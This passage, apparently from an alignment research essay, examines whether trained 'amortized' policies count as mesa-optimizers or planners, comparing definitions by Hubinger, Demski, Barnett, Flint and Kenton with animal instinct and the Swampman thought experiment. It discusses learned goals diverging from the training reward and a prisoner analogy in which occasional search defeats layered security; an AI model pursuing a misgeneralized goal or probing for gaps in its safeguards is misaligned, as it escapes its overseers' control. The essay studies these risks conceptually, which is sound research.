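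Filan asked whether "mesa-optimizer" is the right category to worry about, since a fast table that reproduced everything a dangerous optimizer does would presumably be just as big a problem. Hubinger replied that training would be very unlikely to find such a "tabular mesa-optimizer", because the table would have to contain the results of complex optimization for a huge variety of cases, including cases outside the training data. That is a good reason to expect few such tables, but it does not make one harmless if it exists. Hubinger's reply therefore supports the claim that runtime search is the mechanism most likely to cause trouble, but not the stronger claim that trouble requires runtime search.

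### Planning as three conditions

A more recent definition concerns planning specifically. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and whose designers had given it neither a world model nor a search algorithm. Definitions that presuppose an explicit world model were of little use for such an agent, so they proposed three conditions. An agent plans if

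1. it forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions;
2. it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
3. the plans influence what it does.

The definition allows any method of prediction, including one that a network learned in training and stores in its weights. Bush and colleagues point out that researchers in classical AI and neuroscience define planning in similar ways.

The conditions are narrower than the 2019 definition in that they require sequences of actions, so a network that searched over possible labels for a picture would be an optimizer but not a planner. They are looser in that they do not require an explicitly represented objective. A network that discards plans it predicts will fail could satisfy them even if nobody could find a separate scoring function inside it. The third condition excludes a network that works out a plan that has no effect on its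 actions.

An amortized policy may meet only some of the conditions. Dreamer 4's heads learn to predict a player's actions several steps ahead, which could be called a plan, but they meet the second condition only if the network also predicts what those actions would lead to and evaluates the results. The table agent doesn't meet the first condition because its list holds one step for each cell and it never puts a sequence together.

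Bush and colleagues state that their conditions do not aim to capture background planning, and they acknowledge that "planning" has several meanings in reinforcement learning. Their conditions determine only whether an agent plans when it acts, so they do not show that Dyna or Dreamer trains a policy without planning.

### Borderline cases

Many policies, including the trained Sokoban agent, assign a number to each action and take the action with the largest number. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is already a search, with actions as candidates and numbers as scores. But image classifiers usually pick a category in the same way, and Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimizers. In a typical policy network, the numbers reflect only how strongly training has come to favour each action, and need not be predictions of the action's consequences.

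Dyna's value table is harder to rule out, because its numbers estimate future reward. But programmers wrote the step that compares those numbers, so that step could not make the agent a mesa-optimizer even if it counted as a search. The numbers are also stored answers that no longer change once learning has stopped.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss TreeQN, which estimates a value for each action, as an ordinary value network does, but computes the estimates by running a tree search over predicted states. They regard TreeQN as an optimizer by design, and suggest that an ordinary value network could learn a similar algorithm if it were expressive enough. Whether a network meets the definition therefore depends on how it computes the values, and the final comparison of those values provides very little evidence about that.

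The requirement of an explicit objective raises a different problem. An amortized policy in the corridor could learn to go left whenever the payment *m* in cell 1 exceeded 2*k* + 2. That threshold is right only when each step costs 1; if each step costs *c*, it is 10 − *c*(8 − 2*k*).

On a sensible reading of "explicitly represented", a policy that has learned the threshold 2*k* + 2 does not explicitly represent its objective, because it has no part that takes in a predicted outcome and outputs a score. The step cost helped to determine the threshold, but the policy does not store it separately. If the step cost were 2, the correct threshold would be 4*k* − 6, so both the constant and the coefficient of *k* would have to change, whereas the calculating agent would need only one number changed. A scoring function could be spread over thousands of weights and still meet the requirement, since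 the network could apply it to one candidate after another.

A label also doesn't determine what the objective is. Filan described a badly written maze program with a variable called "my_utility", set to the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" that actually minimises it, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of that variable, because that is what the program selects for. Something inside a network that looks like an objective calls for the same caution, since its meaning depends on how the network uses it.

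Some policies might search only occasionally. A driving policy could handle almost everything without searching but compare two gaps in the traffic before changing lanes. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, not for a separate agent inside it. A reader of their post objected that a network that has learned to use search for various purposes contains an optimizer rather than being one.

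The distinction matters when a policy searches only to make predictions. Suppose the driving policy searches through possible routes to predict which one a pedestrian would prefer, then brakes by habit if that route crosses its own. The policy's search uses an explicit objective, but the objective is the pedestrian's. Taken literally, the definition of an optimizer covers this network. Yet Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective as the criterion by which a mesa-optimizer selects among its possible outputs, and the network doesn't use such a criterion when it brakes. They also suspect that a network able to reason about other people's optimization could reuse the same machinery for its own choices. One of their readers doubted this, objecting that being able to reason about photosynthesis does not make a system able to photosynthesise.

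In practice, Hubinger seems to treat this as a matter of degree. On AXRP he discussed OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at roughly a professional level. He guessed that it had many heuristics and perhaps a little search, but too little for anyone to attribute a coherent mesa-objective to it. He stressed that this was speculation about the network's internals.

The definition also sets no minimum number of candidates. The calculating agent compares only two routes, which is enough in a corridor. Choosing the better of two random candidates provides about 1 bit of optimization, the best of 16 about 4 bits, and the best of 1,000 about 10 bits. A policy that compares two options therefore has very little optimization power of its own, even if it technically searches.

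Counting candidates can also miss real searches, because a search need not hold several candidates at once. Gradient descent keeps a single set of weights and repeatedly improves it, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as a search, though one reader of their post did not think standard learning algorithms looked like search at all. If gradient descent qualifies, so should a network that holds one plan and revises it whenever it predicts a bad result. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists. For a borderline policy, reporting what it compares, how it arrives at the scores and whether the comparison determines the action is more informative than answering only yes or no.

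## Applying definitions that do not require search at runtime

The table agent does not compare moves, yet it reaches cell 7 from every inner cell of the corridor, even after someone pushes it back. The runtime-search criterion does not take that ability into account. Several alignment researchers have proposed definitions that do, and most of these count at least some amortized policies as optimizers or agents. The policies may qualify for reasons other than having been trained by a planner. To check, one can apply each definition to a twin of the table agent that learned the same five entries without a planner, by walking the corridor many times and keeping the moves that earned the most. If a definition classifies both agents the same way, planning during training plays no part in it.

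### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski divides what people call optimization into two kinds. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each and finally outputs one. Trying a bad option wastes only time and does not affect how good the later options are. A control process gets a single run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows one path, and every turn affects which turns it can make next. The other paths are only hypothetical.

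Of these features, the one that matters most to Demski is that the result of every attempt counts. He calls choosing among a row of slot machines a control problem because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull, including the experimental ones. He does this even though every machine stays available and, because the odds never change, early pulls do not affect later ones.

Controllers often contain selection processes or are produced by them. A chess program is a controller because it has to play a single game well, but it examines many options before each move. Demski considers such search the best way known to build powerful controllers. Engineers also use search to design controllers in advance. Demski's example is a neural network that learns from a physics simulation to control a robot. That network is an amortized policy, since selection took place during training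 and the resulting controller may do none itself. The same is true of the twin, because trial-and-error training also selects, by trying options and keeping the better ones.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* distinguishes searching through real things from searching through a representation of them. To find the heaviest rock within a given weight limit, one can compare the rocks themselves on a balance, or weigh each rock, enter the results in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet, perhaps by exactly the same steps. The spreadsheet takes more work, but people can make it before they know the question and reuse it for others, such as which rock is lightest. An amortized policy lacks this advantage. Its trainer may have searched a world model, but the policy stores only the answers to one question. For example, one could not use the table agent's five entries to find the quickest way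 to cell 1.

A co-author of the 2019 paper endorsed Demski's distinction and defended the paper's focus on selection, arguing that search carries over better to new situations. But the co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument and thought that a system might behave coherently in a broad range of conditions without any selection. The co-author would have liked a distinction based purely on behaviour, because behaviour causes the damage, but none of the paper's authors had managed to find one.

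### A rocket that does not search

The missile in Demski's example, which he later called a rocket, has a world model and an objective but does no search. He was not sure that real missiles work this way, but a small calculation shows how one could.

Suppose a rocket will draw level with its target in *T* seconds. The target is *y* metres to the right of the rocket's line of flight and is drifting right at *w* metres per second. The rocket's model predicts that the target will be *y* + *wT* metres to the right when the two draw level. To be there at the same moment, the rocket has to move sideways at a speed of

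u = (y + wT)/T = y/T + w

With *y* = 30, *w* = 5 and *T* = 10, the speed is 8 metres per second. Suppose that after five seconds the target begins to drift left at 5 metres per second. By then the rocket has moved 40 metres to the right and the target is at 55, so *y* is 15, *T* is 5 and *w* is −5. The formula gives −2, and the rocket meets the target 30 metres to the right of its original line. The rocket predicts where the target will be and calculates the one speed that takes it there, without comparing alternative courses.

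This rocket is closer to a planner than the table agent is. Its formula keeps the aim separate from the prediction, so an engineer can make the rocket pass 20 metres to the left of the target just by subtracting 20 inside the brackets. The explicit MPC formula u = −x/2 does not separate the two, although a planner could have produced either formula.

Demski knew of no limit on computation that would keep mesa-optimizers out of learned systems. Even if such a limit existed, he concluded, it might not exclude a rocket-like controller, which chooses its action with a formula that takes only one division and one addition.

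The same author from the 2019 paper doubted that such formulas would suffice for much more complex tasks. If a rocket also had to choose a good target in an area and avoid countermeasures, the author would be somewhat surprised if the best policy contained no search. Demski agreed that the best policy might contain search but found it extremely unclear, partly because nobody had defined "search" well enough to say how sophisticated a system can be without it.

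### Mesa-control

Demski later applied the distinction to learned systems. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he calls a learned system a mesa-searcher if it runs an internal optimization to achieve its objective. A mesa-controller is any learned system that effectively steers towards an objective, with or without search. He includes strategies that have "simply memorized a number of effective interventions", so the table agent and its twin both count as mesa-controllers.

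He makes the category this wide because he sees a continuum between search and memory, with no obvious place to draw a line. The small control problem from explicit MPC, in which a controller has to make (x + u)² + u² as small as possible, can illustrate most of it:

- A brute-force search tries 21 values of *u* between −1 and 1 and keeps the cheapest.
- Newton's method starts from a guess and improves it using the slope and curvature of the cost. Here a single step is enough.
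- Calculus gives u = −x/2 directly.
- A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about *x* and outputs a fixed value of *u* for each set of answers.
- A lookup table stores a value of *u* for every rounded value of *x*.

When *x* is 1, all five can return −0.5. Demski argues that equally effective systems are equally concerning, whatever algorithm they use.

Demski himself asks how a policy that does not search could become effective at pursuing the wrong objective. A planner with the wrong objective can work out good strategies for it as needed. A policy that only stores strategies would have to have memorized them already, and training would not lead it to memorize strategies for an objective it was not trained on. Demski answers that realistic policies compress what they have learned instead of storing it in a lookup table, so they generalize to new cases, and they may do so in the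 wrong direction. Some may also keep knowledge of a goal separate from knowledge of the world and combine the two by formula, as the rocket does.

Demski's essay also contains a good argument for a narrower category. If a system does not represent its goal, there is little reason to expect it to be *systematically* misaligned. One bad habit that persists in new conditions does not make a second likely, let alone one that serves the same wrong end. A driving policy made of a hundred separate habits might go wrong in three of them, with unrelated results. Demski does not think this is enough to exclude mesa-controllers, but he allows that an explicitly represented goal may prove the more useful criterion in practice. That criterion concerns what is in the policy now, so it also classifies the table agent and its twin the same way.

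Richard Ngo objected that "mesa-controller" covers every highly competent policy, and suggested calling them competent policies instead. In response, Demski added the condition that a mesa-controller must not be totally myopic. A system that answers questions without regard to anything beyond the present answer does not steer the world in any particular direction, even if its answers are bad. He was not sure how to define "totally myopic".

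On one simple reading, the table agent meets this condition. From cell 2, a step left earns 4 − 1 = 3 immediately and a step right earns −1, so an agent that chose only by the next reward would step left. The table agent steps right and earns a total of 5 by the end of the episode. It predicts none of these rewards, but its training, like the twin's, scored whole episodes rather than single steps.

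### Malign generalization

Matthew Barnett proposed describing the danger without referring to optimization. He argued that the 2019 definition excludes humans, even though they are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. In his account, the brain relies mostly on heuristics and considers at most three or four alternatives for each action, and there is little reason to think it compares them against an explicit objective.

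He also argued that it excludes genuine failures. In his example, training produces a small network that moves through an environment of chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good way of getting the reward, so the network learns to follow the wall until it can see a key, then move towards it. Only the network's final step, which picks the move with the highest number, resembles a search, although an observer might conclude that the network searches for ways to get as many keys as possible. If the reward comes from opening chests and keys were scarce in training, then in a maze with plenty of keys and few chests the network may go on collecting keys that it cannot use.

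Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It applies when developers train a system for one objective and the system, once in use, does something so bad that they would rather it had failed completely. Because the term describes behavior, no one can tell whether it applies to an amortized policy without observing or predicting what the policy does in new conditions. Whether it applies to the key-seeking network also does not depend on whether a planner trained that network.

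A reader asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, and Barnett acknowledged that he had not argued this point adequately. He relied instead on the example of people, arguing that if they are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers, then danger does not require mesa-optimization.

This argument depends on the claim that people do not search, which several readers disputed. The men who carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 must have compared plans, and people trying to get out of debt compare plans too. Barnett granted that some deliberation like this counts as search, but replied that most of what people do, such as walking or talking to others, is different.

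Another reader answered with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. Bob is much more like Carol as a person, but a prison architect should treat him as the same kind of risk as Alice. If the prison has five layers of security and each works 90% of the time, Carol's chance of finding that all five have failed is only 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Bob will look for a situation in which all five fail at once, though he may take longer than Alice to find it.

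The example is a strong reply to the argument from people because it shows that occasional search can be enough, but it does not show that search is necessary. An accomplice might drill a complete escape plan into a fourth prisoner who never thinks about escape. This prisoner is as dangerous as Alice as long as the prison stays as it was when the accomplice made the plan. If the governor changes the guards' routine, Alice makes a new plan and the fourth prisoner fails. An amortized policy resembles the fourth prisoner, though a policy that has learned many plans may cope with quite a few changes of routine.

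One reader argued that even if heuristics produce most human actions, deliberate choices continuously train those heuristics, so deliberation may be the most important part of the process. Similarly, in Dyna, simulated steps keep updating the values that the agent acts on. But the argument depends on deliberation continuing to train the heuristics, and in a frozen policy the heuristics no longer change.

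One of the 2019 paper's authors sympathized with Barnett and was happy to drop the claim that optimization describes agents well. The author thought it was more important that a system's own goals will in general differ from the reward that selected it. If those goals can differ arbitrarily from the reward, a system that pursues them competently can produce arbitrarily bad results by the reward's standard. This claim requires only that a system has a goal and was selected by some criterion. The author did not want to use the term "malign generalization" alone, because it does not mention goals and so does not identify this source of the problem.

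Planning during training can affect what a policy learns to do, though not whether it meets these definitions. Dreamer 4's policy learns from imagined rewards predicted by a learned reward head. If the head predicts rewards incorrectly, the error becomes part of the criterion that shapes the policy, so the policy may depart from what the developers wanted even if it learns that criterion perfectly. Training on real rewards avoids this source of error, but the policy can still learn a goal that differs from the criterion.

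### Reliable convergence on a target

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of configurations towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. The broad set is called the basin of attraction. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return.

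The corridor with the table agent in it qualifies. The basin is the set of configurations with the agent in any cell from 2 to 7, the target is the configuration with the agent in cell 7, and the agent recovers from being moved. Explicit MPC qualifies for the same reason. When the controller applies u = −x/2, the state halves at each step, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and if a disturbance pushes it to 1.5, it resumes halving from there.

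Flint applies the definition to the whole system, the agent together with its surroundings, and does not assume that some part of it does the optimizing. One of his examples is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after losing branches. He rejects the idea that natural selection is the optimizer here, because it may explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth. By the same reasoning, the planner that filled the corridor list plays no part in taking the agent to cell 7, and the list would work equally well if it had come from trial and error.

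A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley also meets the definition, so meeting it is not very informative. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree. One measure is robustness, the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. The calculating agent is more robust than the table agent because it can also cope with a wall if its model includes the wall.

Retargetability is high if a tiny change to the system gives it a new target and leaves it just as reliable. Raising the reward at cell 1 from 4 to 15 in the calculating agent's model sends that agent there from every inner cell. Sending the table agent there takes five changes. But the one-line policy "always go right" needs only one word changed, so a system can be very easy to retarget without doing any search.

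One reader of Flint's essay asked how small the target set has to be, and whether a system would count if the target left out only a single configuration. Another pointed out that some optimizers do not move gradually from a starting point. For example, a program can minimize a function by differentiating it and solving for the point where the slope is zero, which is how one obtains the control law u = −x/2. On that reader's interpretation, the definition would exclude the calculation that found the best control law but include the controller that merely applies it. The runtime-search criterion gives roughly the opposite result. Someone replied that the computer's initial state could serve as the starting point, in which case the definition would include the calculation.

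### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it tries to go left, the probability is 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns of the change goes left, while a policy that always tries to go right gets the cheese only 30%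 of the time.

To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use causal models, which describe how some variables affect others. They pair each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice or its position, with a "mechanism variable" that holds the rule for setting its value. Experimenters change the rule for an outcome and check whether the rule for the choice also changes. They then repeat the experiment with the effects of the choice cut off. If the system is an agent, the rule for its choice should now stay the same, since the choice no longer makes a difference.

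Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A thermostat alone isn't an agent either, because it would keep turning on the heater even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

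This is the best support any of these definitions gives to the idea of inherited planning. But it supports counting the larger system as a planner. It also does not require the trainer to plan, since a trainer that works by trial and error would also produce a different policy in a changed corridor.

Some amortized policies are harder to classify, such as the one that reads the payment in cell 1 from a sign and goes left whenever that payment is above 2*k* + 2. If the causal model includes the sign as something the policy observes, a change in the payment changes the policy's moves but not its rule. If the model leaves out the sign and treats the payment as part of a mechanism, the rule for each cell seems to adapt to the payment.

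The experiment with the effects cut off can be applied here by disabling the agent's wheels, so that every move leaves it where it is. A calculating agent whose model includes the fault finds all its options equally bad and makes the same default move whatever the sign shows. The amortized policy still chooses left when the payment is high, which suggests that it responds to the sign out of habit. It would pass this test only if its training had also covered broken wheels.

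*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises this dependence on how one draws the model. In the mouse example, the method of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables and none if it omits them, although the two models are essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts make sense only relative to a choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous measure based on how accurately one can predict the system's behaviour by supposing that it has a goal. The table agent and its twin always make the same moves, so they would get the same score.

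### Where the system ends

The same issue came up in comments on an online forum, where zac_kenton (2022) had posted a summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents*. RyanCarey doubted that there was an objective way to decide what counts as a policy in a physical system, and asked whether a spinal reflex does. Another commenter, tom4everitt, who had worked on the paper, answered that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat inherits it from its designers. He contrasted both with "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and can adapt to a new environment without repeating their creation process. He described his thoughts on these as half-developed.

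Suppose the payments at the two ends of the corridor change places, so that cell 1 pays 10 and cell 7 pays 4. Going left is now better from every inner cell. Whether the policy changes depends on what one includes in the system:

| What the system includes | Does its policy change? |
|---|---|
| The table agent alone | No |
| The table agent and a planner whose model has the old payments | No, because planning again produces the same list |
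| The table agent, its planner and engineers who maintain the model | Yes, once the engineers correct the payments |
| The table agent and a trainer that learns from new episodes | Yes, after enough episodes |
| The calculating agent, with the new payments in its model | Yes, at its next move |

The second row limits the claim that a policy together with its trainer is an agent, because the pair adapts to a change only if the change reaches the trainer. If engineers compute an explicit MPC controller from fixed equations, running the same computation again will not correct the controller after the machinery wears down. AlphaZero's training has the rules of the game built in, so it would keep planning by the old rules if the rules changed. In both cases, the larger system adapts only if it includes people who notice the problem.

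Many deployed systems are somewhere between the first row and the fourth, because developers continue to retrain them. Ngo asked whether "mesa-optimizer" is a useful name for a policy that receives a gradient update every minute, or every hour. The definition in *Discovering Agents* suggests comparing the time between updates with the period over which we want to know the system's behavior. Suppose the table agent retrains each night and the payments swap places at noon. From cell 4, it walks to the wrong end all afternoon and earns 1 point instead of 7. It goes left by the next morning if the afternoon gave it enough experience of the new payments. This system therefore adapts over a week but behaves like a frozen policy over an afternoon.

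Even over the week, retraining does not make the policy a mesa-optimizer, because the base optimizer changes the list, and between updates the policy is as fixed as before. An evaluator can therefore judge the policy between updates separately from the policy with its trainer, as long as it is clear which judgment applies to the question at hand.

### The same list from two sources

None of these definitions distinguishes the table agent from its twin. Most consider only what a system does or contains at runtime, and the two agents are the same in both respects. *Discovering Agents* allows the system to include the trainer, but both trainers meet its definition. The wider definitions give good reasons to take a policy seriously when it steers reliably towards an outcome, and those reasons apply whether or not a planner trained it.

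Someone could define a planner as any policy produced by planning. That definition would separate the two agents, but it would give different labels to two identical lists that lead to the same moves in every corridor.

Planning during training can still greatly affect how well a policy steers. Trial and error fills in only the entries that the agent has tried. If the twin had never been in cell 2, it would have no reliable entry there, while a planner with a correct model could fill it in without visiting the cell. A policy that practises in a world model during training, as Dreamer 4's does, may head for its target from many situations that nobody recorded, which in Flint's terms gives it a wider basin of attraction. An evaluator can test for this by placing the policy in such situations, and would have equal reason to worry about a policy that had acquired the same ability by trial and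 error.

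## Comparing the policy with an instinct

The table agent's twin acquired its five entries without any process that predicted where a move would lead. Animals acquired their instincts in much the same way. Natural selection kept the inherited behaviours that had helped earlier animals leave descendants, and an animal alive today can perform them without working out what they are for. The comparison with instinct gives an argument that an amortized policy need not be a planner:

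1. Evolution optimized the behaviour over many generations.
2. An instinct carries the result of that optimization.
3. An animal can act on an instinct without optimizing anything itself.
4. Training is to an amortized policy what evolution is to an instinct.
5. So an amortized policy can act well without optimizing anything itself.

The conclusion is only that the policy *can* do this. It does not show that any particular policy lacks a search, since evolution also produced animals that plan. Biologists have tested the third step, which is a claim about animals. The fourth step is harder to defend when training included planning.

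### Plants and people

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution to separate a system's purpose, which is what it was optimized to do, from its goal, which is what it optimizes for. They treat evolution, to a first approximation, as a base optimizer that selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or by helping relatives. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. People also run goal-directed optimization in their brains, which lets them do things with no evolutionary precedent, such as building computers. They can also lower their genetic fitness, for example by deciding not to have children.

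The same base optimizer, evolution, therefore produced both plants and planners, so we can't tell whether an organism plans just from knowing that evolution shaped it. The same is true of a policy shaped by gradient descent.

Hubinger and colleagues warn in a footnote that evolution is more complicated than this and that they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. People are one case of selection producing an optimizer whose objective differs from the one it was selected for, which is enough for an existence proof but does not tell us how often gradient descent would do the same.

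Ordinary deep learning might produce planners less often than evolution did. Gradient descent sets a network's weights directly, while evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. The funnel creates pressure to compress what evolution produces, which favours search just as a penalty on description length does.

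### The goose and the wasp

In 1887 the psychologist William James defined instinct as the faculty of acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. The University of Basel's *Hardwired Programs*, a teaching text, quotes this definition and illustrates it with the greylag goose. When an egg has rolled out of the nest, the goose places the underside of her beak on top of it and pulls it back, swinging her neck from side to side. If someone takes the egg away, she continues the movement. The ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described this behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938).

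The goose's continued movement after the egg is gone is weaker evidence of a fixed program than it seems. The usual argument is that an animal acting to get the egg back would stop once the egg was gone. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration, asks the user to keep a cursor on a target with a mouse, then disconnects the mouse from the cursor. For some time afterwards, both the user, who can certainly plan, and a simulated feedback controller go on making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target. Continuing for a moment after the object disappears could therefore come from a fixed program, feedback control, or a planner that has not yet noticed the change.

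Lorenz and Tinbergen found more than a fixed program. The goose's sideways corrections are a "taxis", a movement that a stimulus steers. They stop when the egg is gone, while the pull towards the nest continues. So the goose seems to combine a stored movement with a simple feedback controller, and neither part needs to compare possible futures.

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the more famous example. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. According to the popular story, she will do this forty times without pulling the cricket straight in. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story well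 known, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the forty repetitions to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported them in 1879. Fabre also reported that wasps in another colony dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Two American entomologists, George and Elizabeth Peckham, repeated the test on a related wasp, which stopped making the extra visits after four to seven rounds. A popular book of 1931 described both Fabre's test and the Peckhams' in one paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed that book among his references, retold only Fabre's half in 1963, and his is the version philosophers quoted.

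Later experiments also gave mixed results. In the most systematic one Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to 15 different positions around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons.

Repeating the visit may also be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly a response to prey that can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner found that some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow, so a wasp that skipped the visit would need a new way of getting into position. A planner that knew these facts might also go back in every time.

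The wasps that break out of the loop are not necessarily planning either. A rule such as "after four repetitions, pull the prey straight in" needs a counter but no prediction. Gerard Baerends showed in 1941 that one species visits a nest, checks the larva and its remaining food, and adjusts how much it brings later that day and even the next. This takes memory, which a reactive policy may also have. The third step of the argument holds up reasonably well for particular behaviours, but it does not show that the whole animal is inflexible, and one trick that fools a policy is not enough to classify it.

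An instinct is also less clearly fixed than a frozen policy. Lorenz held that experience never modifies an instinct, and he explained flexible behaviour as a sequence of rigid innate parts alternating with learned ones. Brigandt (2004) recounts in *The early theoretical development of Konrad Lorenz* that psychologists attacked this sharp division in the 1950s and 1960s, and that many students of animal behaviour came to see a continuum between innate and learned. When an animal keeps adjusting an inherited behaviour, a Dyna agent that keeps learning while in use is a better comparison than a policy with fixed weights.

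### Trying out actions in imagination

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations rather than maximizing fitness. A person with a sweet tooth, for example, does not eat sweets in order to have more descendants. The taste helped when sugar was scarce, and people still have it where sugar is plentiful.

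An amortized policy that executes what training left in it could still plan, since an adaptation can be an ability to plan as well as a reflex or a taste. Somebody who compares three bakeries before going out is also executing adaptations. When Tooby and Cosmides call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers", they deny that animals pursue fitness, but not that animals pursue other things by planning.

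Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, offers a finer classification, a ladder of creatures that differ in how they get rid of bad options:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and those with bad behaviour die out.
- Skinnerian creatures try various actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures first try actions out in an inner model of the world, so that a bad idea can fail without killing them.
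- Gregorian creatures also use tools, words and methods that others have developed.

The names honour Charles Darwin, the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Richard Gregory, and the philosopher Karl Popper.

The calculating agent is Popperian. The twin was Skinnerian while learning, but behaves like a Darwinian creature once its entries are frozen. Dreamer 4 is harder to classify because its training eliminated bad actions in imagined play, as a Popperian creature does, but the trained policy does not have to imagine anything before it acts.

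A person following a recipe may be the closest match to the policy on Dennett's ladder. Other cooks tried the alternatives, and the person benefits from their failures without repeating them. The person is a Gregorian creature and can no doubt plan as well, but following the recipe doesn't use that ability. The ladder ranks creatures by their abilities, so anyone using it still has to ask whether the system previews its options now or only benefits from previews that took place elsewhere.

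### Whether a purpose is a goal

Some philosophers give selection history a larger role. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but it is there because it pumps, so pumping is its function and thumping is not.

Ruth Millikan developed a related account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing's "proper function" is what its ancestors did that helps to explain why more of them came to exist. One attraction of this view is that it makes sense of defects. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, because the hearts before it pumped. A description of what the weak heart can do now would not show that anything was wrong.

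On such an account, the entries in the corridor list have a real purpose. If a fault changed the entry for cell 4 to "left", the agent would bounce between cells 3 and 4, and we could call this a malfunction rather than just different behaviour. The account fits the twin most directly, because each of its entries survived by earning more than the alternative. A planner, however, may fill in an entry for a cell that no agent ever visited. Millikan's idea of derived functions can cover this case. A chameleon may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, and the pattern still has the function of matching the surface below it, because the colouring mechanism has the function of producing such matches. In the same way, an entry could derive its function from a planner whose function is to find good moves.

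This lets the defender of inherited planning say that the policy has a purpose, but not that it has a goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Hearts and the bottle cap also have purposes on Wright's account, without having goals of that kind. Millikan likewise distinguishes having a purpose from understanding it. Keijzer quotes her as writing that the *Sphex* wasp seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity. Her example relied on the one-sided story about the wasp, but the distinction does not depend on that story.

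A history of selection can also leave the purpose unclear. Frogs flick their tongues at flies, and also at small dark pellets. Philosophers have argued at length over whether the flick is for catching flies, food or small dark moving things, since for earlier frogs these were mostly the same things. Similarly, the entries in the corridor list might be for reaching cell 7, earning the most points or moving right, because all of these coincided in training. Inferring a policy's aim from its history therefore runs into the same ambiguity as the maze with red doors.

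### A duplicate without a history

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body, and by coincidence the tree's matter turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends and write philosophy. Davidson held that it does not recognise the friends, because it never met them, and that it has no thoughts and means nothing by its words. Millikan accepts a similar result, that Swampman's organs have no proper functions because nothing selected them. She regards her account as a theory of what functions are in nature, which need not agree with our first reaction to an imaginary case.

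Coin tosses can produce a Swampman version of the corridor policy. If someone tosses a coin for each of the five inner cells and writes "right" for heads and "left" for tails, the resulting list has a 1 in 32 chance of matching the table agent's. A matching list produced this way has no purpose on the historical accounts, though it works exactly as well as the other two.

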